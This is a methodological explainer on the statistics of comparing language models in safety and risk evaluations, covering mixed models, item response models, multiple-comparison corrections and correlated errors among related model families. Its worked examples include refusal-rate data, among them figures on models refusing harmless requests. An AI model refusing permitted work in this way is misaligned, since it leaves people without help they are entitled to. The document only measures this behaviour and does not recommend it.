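The regressions also have no random effect for the combination of chatbot and invented person. If a chatbot handles one person's story unusually badly, all its conversations with that person may be worse. The regressions would need a term for this to support a claim about new users.

### Item response models

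Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. Its simplest form is a logistic regression with one effect for each test-taker and one for each question, much like the mixed models above.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, treated language models as the test-takers and harmful prompts as the questions. They used 315 prompts in ten languages and collected ten answers to each from 61 configurations, which were 16 models at different sampling settings. This produced about 1.9 million responses. The model for a safe response is

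log(odds of a safe response) = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is a configuration's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's basic difficulty, γ is the language's overall difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty a prompt has in a particular language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that separate safe configurations from unsafe ones more sharply. A mixed model with the usual random effects gives every prompt the same α.

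Separating these parts helped explain the failures. Some of the largest τ values came from badly translated prompts, which are faults in the test rather than in the models. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English rather than in a language with little training data. Grok models, for example, produced harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. However, 20 of the 22 configurations were Grok or DeepSeek, and many were the same model at different settings, so the pattern comes from far fewer than 22 separate models.

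A single safety score makes sense only if models that refuse one kind of harm also tend to refuse others. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing the strength of the main pattern in the responses by that of the next strongest, and required a ratio above 3. The ratio was 7.4 for these prompts but only 3.3 for a second set, where one score per model is harder to defend. The judge graded the answers from 1 to 5, but Zhang and colleagues reduced the grades to safe or unsafe. They did this because most grades were at the extremes and a graded version of the analysis ranked the models the same way.

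### What the extra assumptions buy

NIST compared mixed models with simple averages on results from 22 language models. The tests measured correct answers, not risk. The two methods gave similar estimates of performance on questions like those in the test, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, for example that question difficulty follows a particular distribution. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow.

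The mixed models also showed differences that were not visible in the average scores. A group of language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On the task involving simple tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task that asked whether arguments were valid, more of the variation was between answers to the same question. In a risk study, the same kind of analysis could distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on any prompt. A developer could address the first problem by fixing particular weaknesses, but the second would need a more general remedy.

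A Bayesian mixed model can give more stable estimates when there is little data. This is mainly because of partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves it further if the group has less data. The model also uses a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for fitting such models and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

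Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts across many categories, but to 2 of the 5 prompts about weapons, or 40%. If a regression that pools the categories gives the overall average as much weight as ten extra prompts, one of which got a harmful answer, the estimate for weapons becomes (2 + 1)/(5 + 10) = 20%. Pooling reduces the risk of reading too much into five prompts. But if the model really is worse on weapons, pooling understates the problem, so a safety report should also show the raw counts.

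Pooling also helps when most combinations of model and task have no data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 54 models, 13 types of supporting software and 1,117 tasks, with fewer than 4% of the possible combinations observed. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement describes AI agents that always solved some tasks and never solved others. A statistical model that allowed success rates to vary more widely fitted those results better than the standard one.

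### When the regression breaks down

If one model never fails, the odds ratio between it and any model that sometimes fails is infinite, a problem called perfect separation. Suppose model A is harmless on all 100 prompts and model B is harmful on 10 of them. Ordinary logistic regression keeps increasing the coefficient until the software stops, and the standard error grows even faster. The usual p-value depends on the ratio of the two, so it can be close to 1, although McNemar's exact test gives 0.002. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever enabled harm under the basic instructions.

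Two remedies are a penalised regression, such as Firth's method, and a weak prior that keeps the coefficients finite. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 for each model's log-odds. This puts 95% of the prior probability on failure rates between about 0.7% and 99.3%, so it has little effect on the estimate when failures are common. But if the true rate could be one in 10,000, the prior would pull the estimate upwards, and an exact interval for the rate is a better guide.

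Weidener and colleagues compared Anthropic's models with others. Anthropic's models refused every prompt about the most dangerous proteins, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those prompts, and the odds ratio fell from 21.0 to 12.9. Leaving out these prompts avoids the numerical problem, but the comparison then covers only less dangerous requests.

Another common failure is a variance estimate of exactly zero, such as *SHARP* reported, which often happens by chance in small studies. In the earlier example with six prompts and ten answers per cell, the estimated model-by-prompt variance is the interaction mean square minus the within-cell mean square, divided by ten, or (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the true variance were 0.1, the interaction mean square would be smaller than the within-cell mean square about a quarter of the time, and the software would report zero. The regression would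 then behave as if the term were absent and could give p-values that are too small. To avoid this, a researcher can average the answers in each cell before testing, or use a prior that keeps the variance above zero.

GEE, like other clustered methods, becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. Weidener and colleagues' odds ratio of 21.0 has a 95% interval from 14.6 to 30.3 when the data are clustered by prompt. Clustering by model, which suits a claim about developers, widens the interval to 5.7 to 77.6. Even this wider interval is probably too narrow, since only four of the 18 models are Anthropic's.

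Small-sample corrections to the standard errors help. So does replacing the normal distribution with the wider t-distribution, which alone would widen the interval to about 5.1 to 86. A permutation test with one refusal rate per model avoids the approximation. Of the 3,060 ways to choose four models from 18, eight, including the real one, give an average refusal rate at least as high as that of Anthropic's four, so p is 0.003. This test still treats three successive versions of Opus as separate evidence.

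## How should many comparisons be corrected?

K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The eleven models in *SHARP* make 55 pairs, and comparing every pair in ten harm categories takes 550 tests. If the models did not differ, about 28 of those tests would still give p < 0.05 on average.

A correction raises the evidence needed to call each result significant. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set, or family, of tests. Others limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Both rates depend on which tests are counted as one family.

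### Choosing the family

*Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) discusses a trial with three new treatments and a control. All six pairwise comparisons could form one family. If the main goal is to compare the new treatments with the control, those three comparisons can form one family and the comparisons among the new treatments can form another. By the paper's criterion, tests belong in the same family when the researcher will summarise them in one conclusion.

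Suppose a new model gives more harmful answers than the current one, with p = 0.004. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests in the family, so whether this difference is significant depends on how many other comparisons were planned.

| Family | Tests | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This pair only, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| The new model against each of ten others | 10 | 0.005 | Yes |
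| All pairs of eleven models | 55 | 0.0009 | No |
| All pairs in ten harm categories | 550 | 0.00009 | No |

Correcting for a larger family of comparisons also requires more prompts. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) asks whether a test set is large enough to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, the models ranked fifth and sixth are 1.9 points apart. Kotawala's formula gives 5,786 questions for that comparison alone, about 9,600 if it is one of nine comparisons between models adjacent in the ranking, and about 12,400 if it is one of all 45 pairwise comparisons. The gap is significant in either family (p = 0.00006), but the benchmark's 12,032 questions meet Kotawala's standard only for the smaller one.

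The correction has to cover every test the researchers ran, not only the ones they report. *evalci* tested all 36 pairs of nine models, so it corrects for 36 comparisons, although it highlights only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Lin advises researchers to decide at the design stage how to handle multiple tests, and to report how they handled them.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With m tests at 0.05/m each, the probability of at least one false positive is therefore at most 0.05, no matter how the tests are related.

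Holm's method makes the same guarantee with less loss of power. For the invented table, the paired p-values are 0.003 for A and C, 0.076 for A and B, and 0.20 for B and C. Holm takes them from smallest to largest:

1. Compare 0.003 with 0.05/3 = 0.017. It is smaller, so A and C differ significantly.
2. Compare 0.076 with 0.05/2 = 0.025. It is larger, so stop. Neither remaining pair is significant.

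If the difference between A and B had been significant, the Holm procedure would next have tested B against C at the 0.05 level. Although the omnibus test on this table is significant, the only pairwise claim supported is therefore that C is riskier than A, and model B's place remains unsettled.

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines an adjusted p-value as the smallest error rate at which the procedure would reject the hypothesis. Holm's method gives adjusted p-values of 0.008, 0.15 and 0.20.

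Holm's relaxed thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose N of the null hypotheses are true. Until Holm's method rejects one of them, all N remain to be tested, so the threshold is at most 0.05/N. A false positive therefore requires at least one of those N p-values to fall below 0.05/N, and the probability of that is at most N × 0.05/N, or 5%.

Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. The gain is largest when many differences are obvious. In *evalci*'s ranking, 33 of the 36 pairs differed clearly, so Holm multiplies the smallest of the remaining three p-values by 3, while Bonferroni would multiply it by 36. Hochberg's method uses Holm's thresholds but can reject more because it starts from the largest p-value. However, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter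 Selection* (2026) notes that Hochberg's guarantee needs extra assumptions, such as independent tests.

### Tukey and Dunnett

Tukey's test compares every pair of averages. It asks how far apart the highest and lowest of K averages would fall by chance if the models did not differ. Two models differ significantly if the gap between them is at least

q × √(residual mean square / number of prompts)

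The value of q depends on the number of models and the degrees of freedom. For the invented table it is 3.88, so the gap has to be at least 3.88 × √(0.8/6) = 1.42 points. Only A and C are that far apart.

B is exactly one point from each of the others, so Tukey's test treats those two gaps alike, although paired tests give p-values of 0.076 and 0.20. Tukey's test uses one noise level for all pairs, which is right only under sphericity. Mandujano Reyes recommends the standard version only for complete tables without clusters. With a mixed model, Tukey's correction is approximate, and Holm or Bonferroni is safer.

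Dunnett's test suits a study that compares several models with one reference, such as a developer's current release. For K models, it makes K − 1 comparisons instead of K(K − 1)/2, and it accounts for their shared reference. With A as the reference, the gap needed for significance in the invented table falls to 1.33 points. With eleven models and many prompts, a significant difference has to be at least about 3.2 standard errors for Tukey's test and 2.7 for Dunnett's, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

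In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) used Dunnett's test to compare seven models with Gemini 3.1 Pro on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Three models differed significantly from Gemini in how often they answered yes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the published statistic corresponds to an uncorrected p of 0.07. Dunnett's correction raises it to 0.32, and Bonferroni would raise it to 0.52.

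Researchers have to choose the reference model before they know the results, because picking the safest-looking model afterwards in effect means searching all the pairs of models.

### Is an omnibus test needed first?

Bonferroni, Holm, Tukey and Dunnett each control the family-wise error rate without an omnibus test, though Mandujano Reyes recommends running one before any pairwise comparison. Requiring a significant omnibus result first can hide a real difference, because a single risky model among many similar ones may not raise F enough to reach significance. Hemerik notes that a test based on the largest gap can have more power than the F-test when few models differ.

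An omnibus test is enough if the only question is whether the choice of model matters. It is necessary when the follow-up tests depend on it to limit false positives. With three models, a significant omnibus test allows each pair to be tested at 0.05 with no further correction. If all three models are equal, the omnibus test limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. If they are not all equal, at most one pair can be equal, so only one false positive is possible, and testing that pair at 0.05 limits its chance to 5%. In the invented table, even this lenient rule finds a significant difference only between A and C.

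The shortcut fails with more models. Suppose nine models are equally risky and a tenth is much worse. The omnibus test will almost always be significant, and the 36 pairs among the nine will then produce 1.8 false positives on average. Hemerik describes a stepwise extension, the Tukey-Welsch procedure, that avoids this problem. It tests all the models together, then every group with one model fewer, and so on. It tests the smaller groups within a group only if the models in that group differed significantly, and it uses a stricter threshold for the smallest groups.

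### What correlation between tests does

In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs without correction gave at least one significant difference in 19.2% of runs. Six independent tests would have done so in 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5% of runs. Bonferroni correction reduced the simulated rate to 4.2%.

The rate is below 26.5% because the comparisons share models. If one model does badly by chance, it looks worse than all three others at once, so false positives occur together in fewer runs. The average number of false positives per run does not change.

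Bonferroni is valid under any correlation between tests, but it becomes too strict when they are strongly correlated. In comparisons of all pairs of four models, it is only slightly stricter than necessary. It requires a gap of 2.64 standard errors, while Tukey's method, which accounts for the models that pairs share, requires 2.57. The excess is larger when researchers compare the same models on several harm categories or scores that rise and fall together.

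A permutation test can recover some of this lost power by accounting for the correlation in the data. The researcher shuffles the scores as before but records only the largest difference from each shuffle, then compares every real difference with that list. In the invented table, the researcher tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to reverse all three pairwise differences together, which preserves the correlation between them. Only 2 of the 64 patterns give any pair an average gap of at least 2 points, so the corrected p-value for A and C is 2/64 = 0.03. This is the same as the uncorrected permutation value, which Bonferroni or Holm would have tripled to 0.09. For the two 1-point gaps, 36 patterns have a largest gap of at least 1 point, so the corrected p-value is 36/64 = 0.56.

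This version assumes that the prompts are independent and that differences between equally risky models are symmetric around zero. If some categories are much noisier than others, dividing each average difference by its standard error keeps the noisiest from dominating the list. In the simulations from *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), a method of this kind had 20% to 250% more power than Holm, and the gains were largest with many highly correlated tests.

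### Limiting the share of false positives

With hundreds of tests, researchers may accept a few false positives if most of their findings are real. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on up to 0.05.
3. Find the largest p-value that is below its threshold. Declare it and all smaller ones significant.

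Mandujano Reyes tested all 15 pairs of the six models that answered MMLU-Pro questions. Five pairs had p < 0.05, and all five remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The fifth-smallest p-value was 0.010, below its threshold of 5 × 0.05/15 = 0.017, and the sixth was 0.051, above its threshold of 0.020.

| Correction | Significant pairs out of 15 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 3 |
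| Holm | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 5 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 3 |

Benjamini-Hochberg is proven to control the error rate when tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. The proof doesn't cover two-sided comparisons of all pairs, although in practice the error rate usually stays close to the target. Benjamini-Yekutieli is valid under any dependence between tests. It divides each Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 3.3 for 15 tests and 6.9 for 550, so it can be stricter than Holm when few differences are real.

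A false discovery rate applies to a list of results as a whole, not to any single result. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, found significant differences in 34 of 36 pairs of models after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. At a 5% rate, one or two of those 34 may be false positives. The most doubtful are three differences between models ranked next to each other, which have adjusted p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

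Under Benjamini-Hochberg, obvious differences also make it easier for doubtful ones to count as significant. Judging by the published accuracies, the last three pairs in *evalci*'s ranking have uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. None of them is significant under Holm, but all three would be under Benjamini-Hochberg, because the 33 clear differences raise their thresholds to almost 0.05. A study could therefore make close comparisons look more secure by adding a model that is plainly worse than the rest. Holm is the better choice for a claim about one named pair, such as a warning that C is riskier than B.

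### From pairs to a ranking

Overlap between two models' confidence intervals does not test whether the models differ, though readers often use it to judge a ranking. Two 95% intervals with equal standard errors stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates is 3.9 standard errors, but for independent estimates a gap of 2.8 is significant at 0.05. Pairing results by prompt lowers the threshold for significance further, because it removes the variation between prompts that each model's own interval still includes.

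In the invented table, the intervals for A (1.5 to 6.5) and C (3.1 to 8.9) overlap, yet the paired p-value is 0.003. In the MMLU-Pro data, three differences remain significant after Bonferroni correction, and two of them are between models with overlapping intervals. One of these two pairs is Mistral-7B-v0.1 (26.8% to 31.4%) and Yi-6B (23.1% to 27.5%).

Checking whether 95% confidence intervals overlap does not correct for the number of pairs compared. If the intervals of two independent estimates just fail to overlap, the p-value is about 0.006, which is too large to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all pairs of eleven models.

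Ranking models strictly from safest to riskiest implies that each model differs from its neighbours, and these are usually the least certain differences. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in *evalci*'s ranking and two of the eight in *APEX-Accounting* were not significant. Fewer of the *evalci* gaps might be non-significant with a paired test, which was impossible because only the overall accuracies were public.

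It is more accurate to report groups of models that do not differ significantly from one another, but the groups must be allowed to overlap. In the invented table, A and B form one group and B and C another. Splitting the ranking into separate bands wherever neighbouring models differ significantly can mislead. In the MMLU-Pro data, none of the five gaps between neighbours is significant, so this rule would put all six models in one band, even though the best and worst differ with p < 0.001. The pairwise results instead give three overlapping groups of four models each.

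### Exploratory work and missed hazards

Some researchers object to any correction. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman argued that reducing false positives among true null hypotheses means missing more real effects. He also argued that correction treats chance as the default explanation for everything observed, whereas scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. He thought scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

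Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, argues that correction does not require believing that every effect is due to chance. Even if only two null hypotheses in a study are true, the probability of a false positive can be about double the intended rate. Researchers can remedy low power with a larger sample or, if that is impossible, hold back their conclusions until a better study confirms them. Frane also rejects the common idea that tests planned in advance need no correction.

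Parker and Weir take a middle position in *Multiple secondary outcome analyses*, arguing that an uncorrected result can stand if readers interpret it precisely, since the error rate for that one comparison is unchanged. Rubin, in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, similarly sees no need to correct for questions a researcher is not asking. This is reasonable for a comparison fixed in advance and reported whatever the outcome. It does not protect a researcher who runs 550 tests and writes about the category where model C looked worst, because the researcher chose that comparison after seeing the results. Frane notes that if researchers planned no specific tests, it may be impossible to say how many they could have chosen from. They then cannot correct meaningfully, and correcting only for the tests they formally ran gives false security.

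Whether correction is needed also depends on the decision. Suppose five harm categories are independent and a developer will call a new model safer if it does significantly better in any one of them. Without correction, a model that is no safer has a 23% chance of being called safer. If the developer requires a significant improvement in all five, no correction is needed, because one false positive is not enough for the model to be called safer.

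Rothman's concern about missed effects is especially important when the effect is a hazard, because a false negative may leave a dangerous model in use, while a false positive may lead a developer to investigate a harmless difference. Suppose a real difference in risk is three standard errors. A single test at the 0.05 level detects it 85% of the time. Bonferroni correction over 550 tests reduces this to 18%, and restoring it to 85% would take 2.7 times as many prompts in every category.

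Screening and confirmation can be separate steps. A researcher could flag every comparison with p < 0.05, then retest only those on fresh prompts, correcting for the number flagged. If 40 comparisons are flagged and each retest uses twice as many prompts, the chance of detecting and confirming the same difference is about 72%, and the family-wise error rate in the retest stays at or below 5%. The retest has to use only the new prompts, because the comparisons were flagged for looking extreme on the old ones. Where the possible harm is severe, a developer can act on a flag before the retest finishes.

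## What changes when the models are related to one another?

Studies of risk behaviour often include several models from one developer or built on the same base model. Even rival companies train their models on much of the same public text. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes some comparisons more precise and others less certain.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. Among 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

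Among the 349 models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher in that set and 13.5 points higher in the set of 71. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points in the smaller set. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors. Kim and colleagues note that part of the accuracy effect may arise because some wrong answers are closer to being right.

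The direction of these effects is more certain than their exact size. The regression treats 60,726 pairs of models as independent observations, but each model appears in 348 of them. Because of this pseudoreplication, the standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points are probably far too small.

Newer studies disagree about whether models from the same family make more similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They averaged each model's error on each question and correlated these averages between models. The correlation was 0.833 for models from the same family and 0.825 for models from different families (p = 0.36). It was higher for models of the same generation than for other models, at 0.871 against 0.824 (p = 0.02).

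Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did find a family effect in another 15 open-weight models. They judged whether claims were true using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But same-family pairs accepted the same false claim only slightly more often than cross-family pairs (9.8% against 8.9%), and with a different kind of probe they did so less often.

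The reason is that shared failures depend on the models' failure rates as well as on the correlation r:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each fail on 20% of prompts, they fail together on 4% when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.26, and 9.8% when r is 0.36. A small difference in the models' failure rates can change the joint rate by more than the increase from 8.2% to 9.8%. Both studies compare pairs drawn from only 15 models, so neither establishes how much model family matters.

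All three studies measured mistakes about facts or quantities. Risk behaviour also depends on what each developer trains a model to refuse, and the correlations between models can be quite different. On the protein-design requests in RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Anthropic models, from −0.23 to −0.33. When the researchers grouped models by which requests they refused, GPT-5.4 Mini was in the same group as Anthropic's models and GPT-5.5 was in another.

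### Independent within a prompt, correlated across prompts

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) assumes that different models' answers to the same prompt are independent. Each model generates its answer with fresh randomness, so once we know how likely each model is to fail on a prompt, one model's answer gives no information about another's. Errors can still be correlated across prompts because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, the models' chances of failing rise and fall together.

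Suppose two models each fail 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half, and their answers to any one prompt are independent. Over the whole set, each model fails half the time, but both fail on the same prompt 34% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.36. If their failures were independent over the whole set, both would fail 25% of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both kinds of dependence. Within one run of the experiment, a model's repeated answers to a question were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03) after they subtracted its average error on that question in that run. When they instead subtracted its average over all runs, a correlation of up to 0.65 remained, because some models' runs used different versions of the prompt. Across questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59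 if they came from different models.

Relatedness between models matters only when a claim extends to new prompts or new models. If the claim is about named models on a fixed list of prompts, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the answers.

### Why relatedness helps one claim and weakens another

When a researcher compares two specific models on the same prompts, a positive correlation between their scores makes the estimated difference more precise, because pairing the scores removes the variation they share. If the models' scores vary equally, a pair with a correlation of 0.36 needs about 14% fewer prompts than a pair with a correlation of 0.26 to reach the same precision.

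When a claim is about a class of models, such as open models or one developer's models, related models don't provide independent evidence. If a base model had poor safety training, every version built on it may be risky for that reason, and testing five versions counts the same cause five times.

Suppose a researcher samples F families from a class and tests M models from each. Leaving aside the uncertainty from prompts, the squared standard error of the class average is

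SE² = between-family variance / F + within-family variance / (F × M)

This has the same form as Miller's formula for prompts and repeated answers. Adding models to each family shrinks only the second term. In the table below, failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between families and 5 points within them.

| Families | Models per family | Standard error of the class average |
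|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 5 | 5.9 points |
| 15 | 1 | 2.9 points |

Fifteen models from three families are barely more informative than three models, while 15 models from 15 families more than halve the standard error.

A published correlation between models' errors cannot go directly into this formula, because the formula depends on whether related models have similar overall failure rates, not on whether they fail on the same prompts. For example, one model can fail on every prompt that another fails on and on twice as many others, which makes its failure rate three times as high.

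### What an effective number of models means

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, had five models vote on whether each of 63,529 software packages was relevant to cryptography. If the votes had been independent, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 0.378. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. This ratio is the design effect. Dividing the five models by it gives 1.6, so they concluded that the five models provided as much information as about 1.6 independent evaluations. The implied correlation between votes is about 0.52. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more models can't raise the effective number of independent evaluations above 2.

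The 1.6 describes how precisely the pooled votes estimate the overall rate of yes votes. If five models each answered the same 100 prompts in a risk study with the same correlation, their 500 responses would estimate the models' average failure rate on prompts of that kind about as precisely as 160 independent responses.

The effective number is a poorer guide to how well a majority vote corrects mistakes, because it counts agreement on correct answers as redundancy. Five perfect classifiers would agree on every package, so their effective number would be 1.

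This figure is also not the sample size for comparing the models with one another, where the correlation is an advantage. If two of the models had equal rates of yes votes, a correlation of 0.52 would remove about half the variance of the difference between them. The figure is not the sample size for a claim about a class of models either. The calculation takes these five models as given and measures variation across packages, so it can't show how other models would vote.

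### Open against closed models

Suppose a researcher tests six unrelated families of models. Three are open, meaning anyone can download them, and three are closed, meaning users can reach them only through a company's service. The open families give harmful responses to 20%, 25% and 30% of prompts, and the closed families to 5%, 10% and 15%.

Every open family did worse than every closed one, but a two-sided permutation test over families gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest this design allows. There are 20 ways to label three of the six families as open, and the observed labelling and its mirror image are the two most extreme, so the p-value is 2/20. More prompts would make the estimate of each family's rate more precise, but they would not lower this minimum, which depends on the number of families.

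| Families on each side | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A t-test on the six family averages gives p = 0.02 and a 95% interval of 3.7 to 26.3 points for the difference. The p-value is lower because the t-test assumes that family averages follow a normal distribution, and six families are too few to check that assumption.

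Testing more versions of each family can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Five versions of each of the six families make 30 models, and shuffling the open and closed labels among individual models allows p-values as small as one in 78 million. If the versions within a family are practically identical, and open and closed families are equally risky on average, a t-test that treats all 30 models as independent would find a significant difference 48% of the time. To avoid this, the researcher has to keep each family together when shuffling or average its versions into a single score.

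Some developers release both open and closed models, which allows a better comparison. Google, for example, has the open Gemma models and the closed Gemini models. Comparing open and closed models within each developer is a paired design, which removes the effect of whatever a developer's models have in common. A two-sided permutation test on these pairs needs at least six developers to give a p-value below 0.05. Even then, a significant difference would not show that openness was the cause, because the open models may be smaller or older than the closed ones.

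### One provider against the rest

The provider comparison in RefusalBench shows how much the choice of claim matters. The regression compares four Anthropic models with 14 models from 11 other companies. After adjusting for task type and how dangerous the protein was, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others.

The narrower of the two earlier intervals, which is clustered by prompt, supports the claim that these four models would refuse further requests of this kind much more often than the other 14 models tested, taken together.

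The same interval is too narrow for a claim about Anthropic's models in general, including ones not yet released. A mixed model fitted to the same data gave a variance in the log-odds of 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts. A model one standard deviation above average has about 5.2 times the average odds of refusing, compared with 2.5 times for a prompt one standard deviation above average. Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval, clustered by model, "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question" because clustering by prompt leaves out the larger source of variation.

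Even the wider interval is calculated as if the four Anthropic models were separate evidence, but they may share a content filter as well as training. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse, every Anthropic refusal came from a content filter in the company's service. In the main test, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code. If one filter caused most of the refusals, the four models' results are closer to four measurements of one system.

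Weidener and colleagues also describe provider identity as the dominant driver of differences in refusal. This claim is about providers in general, but the regression has only one provider, Anthropic, on one side of the comparison. By company average, Anthropic refused 79% of requests, second among the 12 companies to Moonshot's 95%. A company chosen at random would rank first or second with probability 2/12, or 0.17. Even if Anthropic had ranked first, the corresponding probability would have been 1/12, or 0.08.

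A general provider effect would mean that models from the same company resemble one another more than models from different companies. Testing that requires many companies with several models each, but only four companies have more than one model in the regression. The results are mixed. Google's two models refused 8% and 1% of requests, while OpenAI's refused 66% and 21%.

### Ways of handling related models

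A mixed model can keep every language model in the analysis by adding a random effect for its family:

log(odds of a harmful response) = β(class) + f(family) + m(model) + u(prompt)

The term f represents what related models share, so uncertainty about the difference between classes depends mainly on the number of families. Repeated answers and claims about new prompts also require terms that let the effect of a prompt differ between models and classes. This approach needs a fair number of families, because with three or four the software may estimate the family variance as zero.

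A simpler remedy is to keep one model per family. Linguists have long done this with languages, which inherit features from common ancestors. In *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) describe a sample of 50 languages with no more than one from each of the largest known groupings. They point out that this method discards most of the data, sometimes leaving too little for a test, and that it cannot guarantee independence, because two families may share an ancestor that nobody has identified.

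Language models can also be related without public disclosure. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 165 models by their one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number, and could not distinguish one company's flagship model from an open-weight Qwen model. Such a test can flag pairs that may be related, but it is not reliable enough to assign families by itself, since it identified a model's documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

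Averaging the models in each family is usually better than picking one, because it uses all the data and stops the researcher from picking whichever model gives a convenient result. It does not account for relationships between models that the researcher is unaware of.

Biologists had the same problem with related species and, as Macklin-Cordes and Round put it, changed the statistics to suit the data. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein showed that treating species as independent exaggerates statistical significance. Phylogenetic comparative methods instead use a family tree and assume that two species are more alike the more evolutionary history they share. The tree can represent degrees of relatedness that a single family label would miss. For example, a fine-tuned copy of a language model is more closely related to the original than the developer's next-generation model is.

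The models' family tree is hard to draw because developers seldom publish a model's full ancestry, and some models are mergers of several others. Models can also behave alike without common descent. Training one model on another's outputs can pass on behaviour, and a shared environment can produce similarities, as when unrelated species both become smaller on islands. A shared environment may explain the resemblance that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between models of the same generation.

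Ancestry may also be a poor predictor of risk behaviour. If someone fine-tunes a copy of a model to stop it refusing, the copy shares nearly all of the original's history but behaves very differently on harmful requests. Before correcting for ancestry, researchers can measure how closely scores follow the models' family tree, a property known as phylogenetic signal.

When the models come from only a few families, it is often best to simply describe the results. A paper can list every model's failure rate, grouped by family, and report, for example, that all three open families had higher rates than all three closed ones. Readers can then see the pattern and how few families it is based on, without a p-value that depends on doubtful assumptions.

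### When the tested models are the whole population

The models tested may, however, be the only ones that matter. A hospital choosing among five models it can license needs only to know which of them is safest. In that case the models are fixed, and uncertainty comes only from the prompts and answers. For a laboratory choosing among the 18 models in the RefusalBench regression, the interval clustered by prompt is the right one.

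The reply is weaker when a paper makes a claim about open models or a developer's models in general. The list of tested models is seldom complete. Kim and colleagues mention one leaderboard with more than 2,000 models. The list also goes out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless requests in RefusalBench, and its successor refused 77%. Readers who see that one class of models is riskier will usually expect this to hold for the next release, so they are treating the tested models as a sample.

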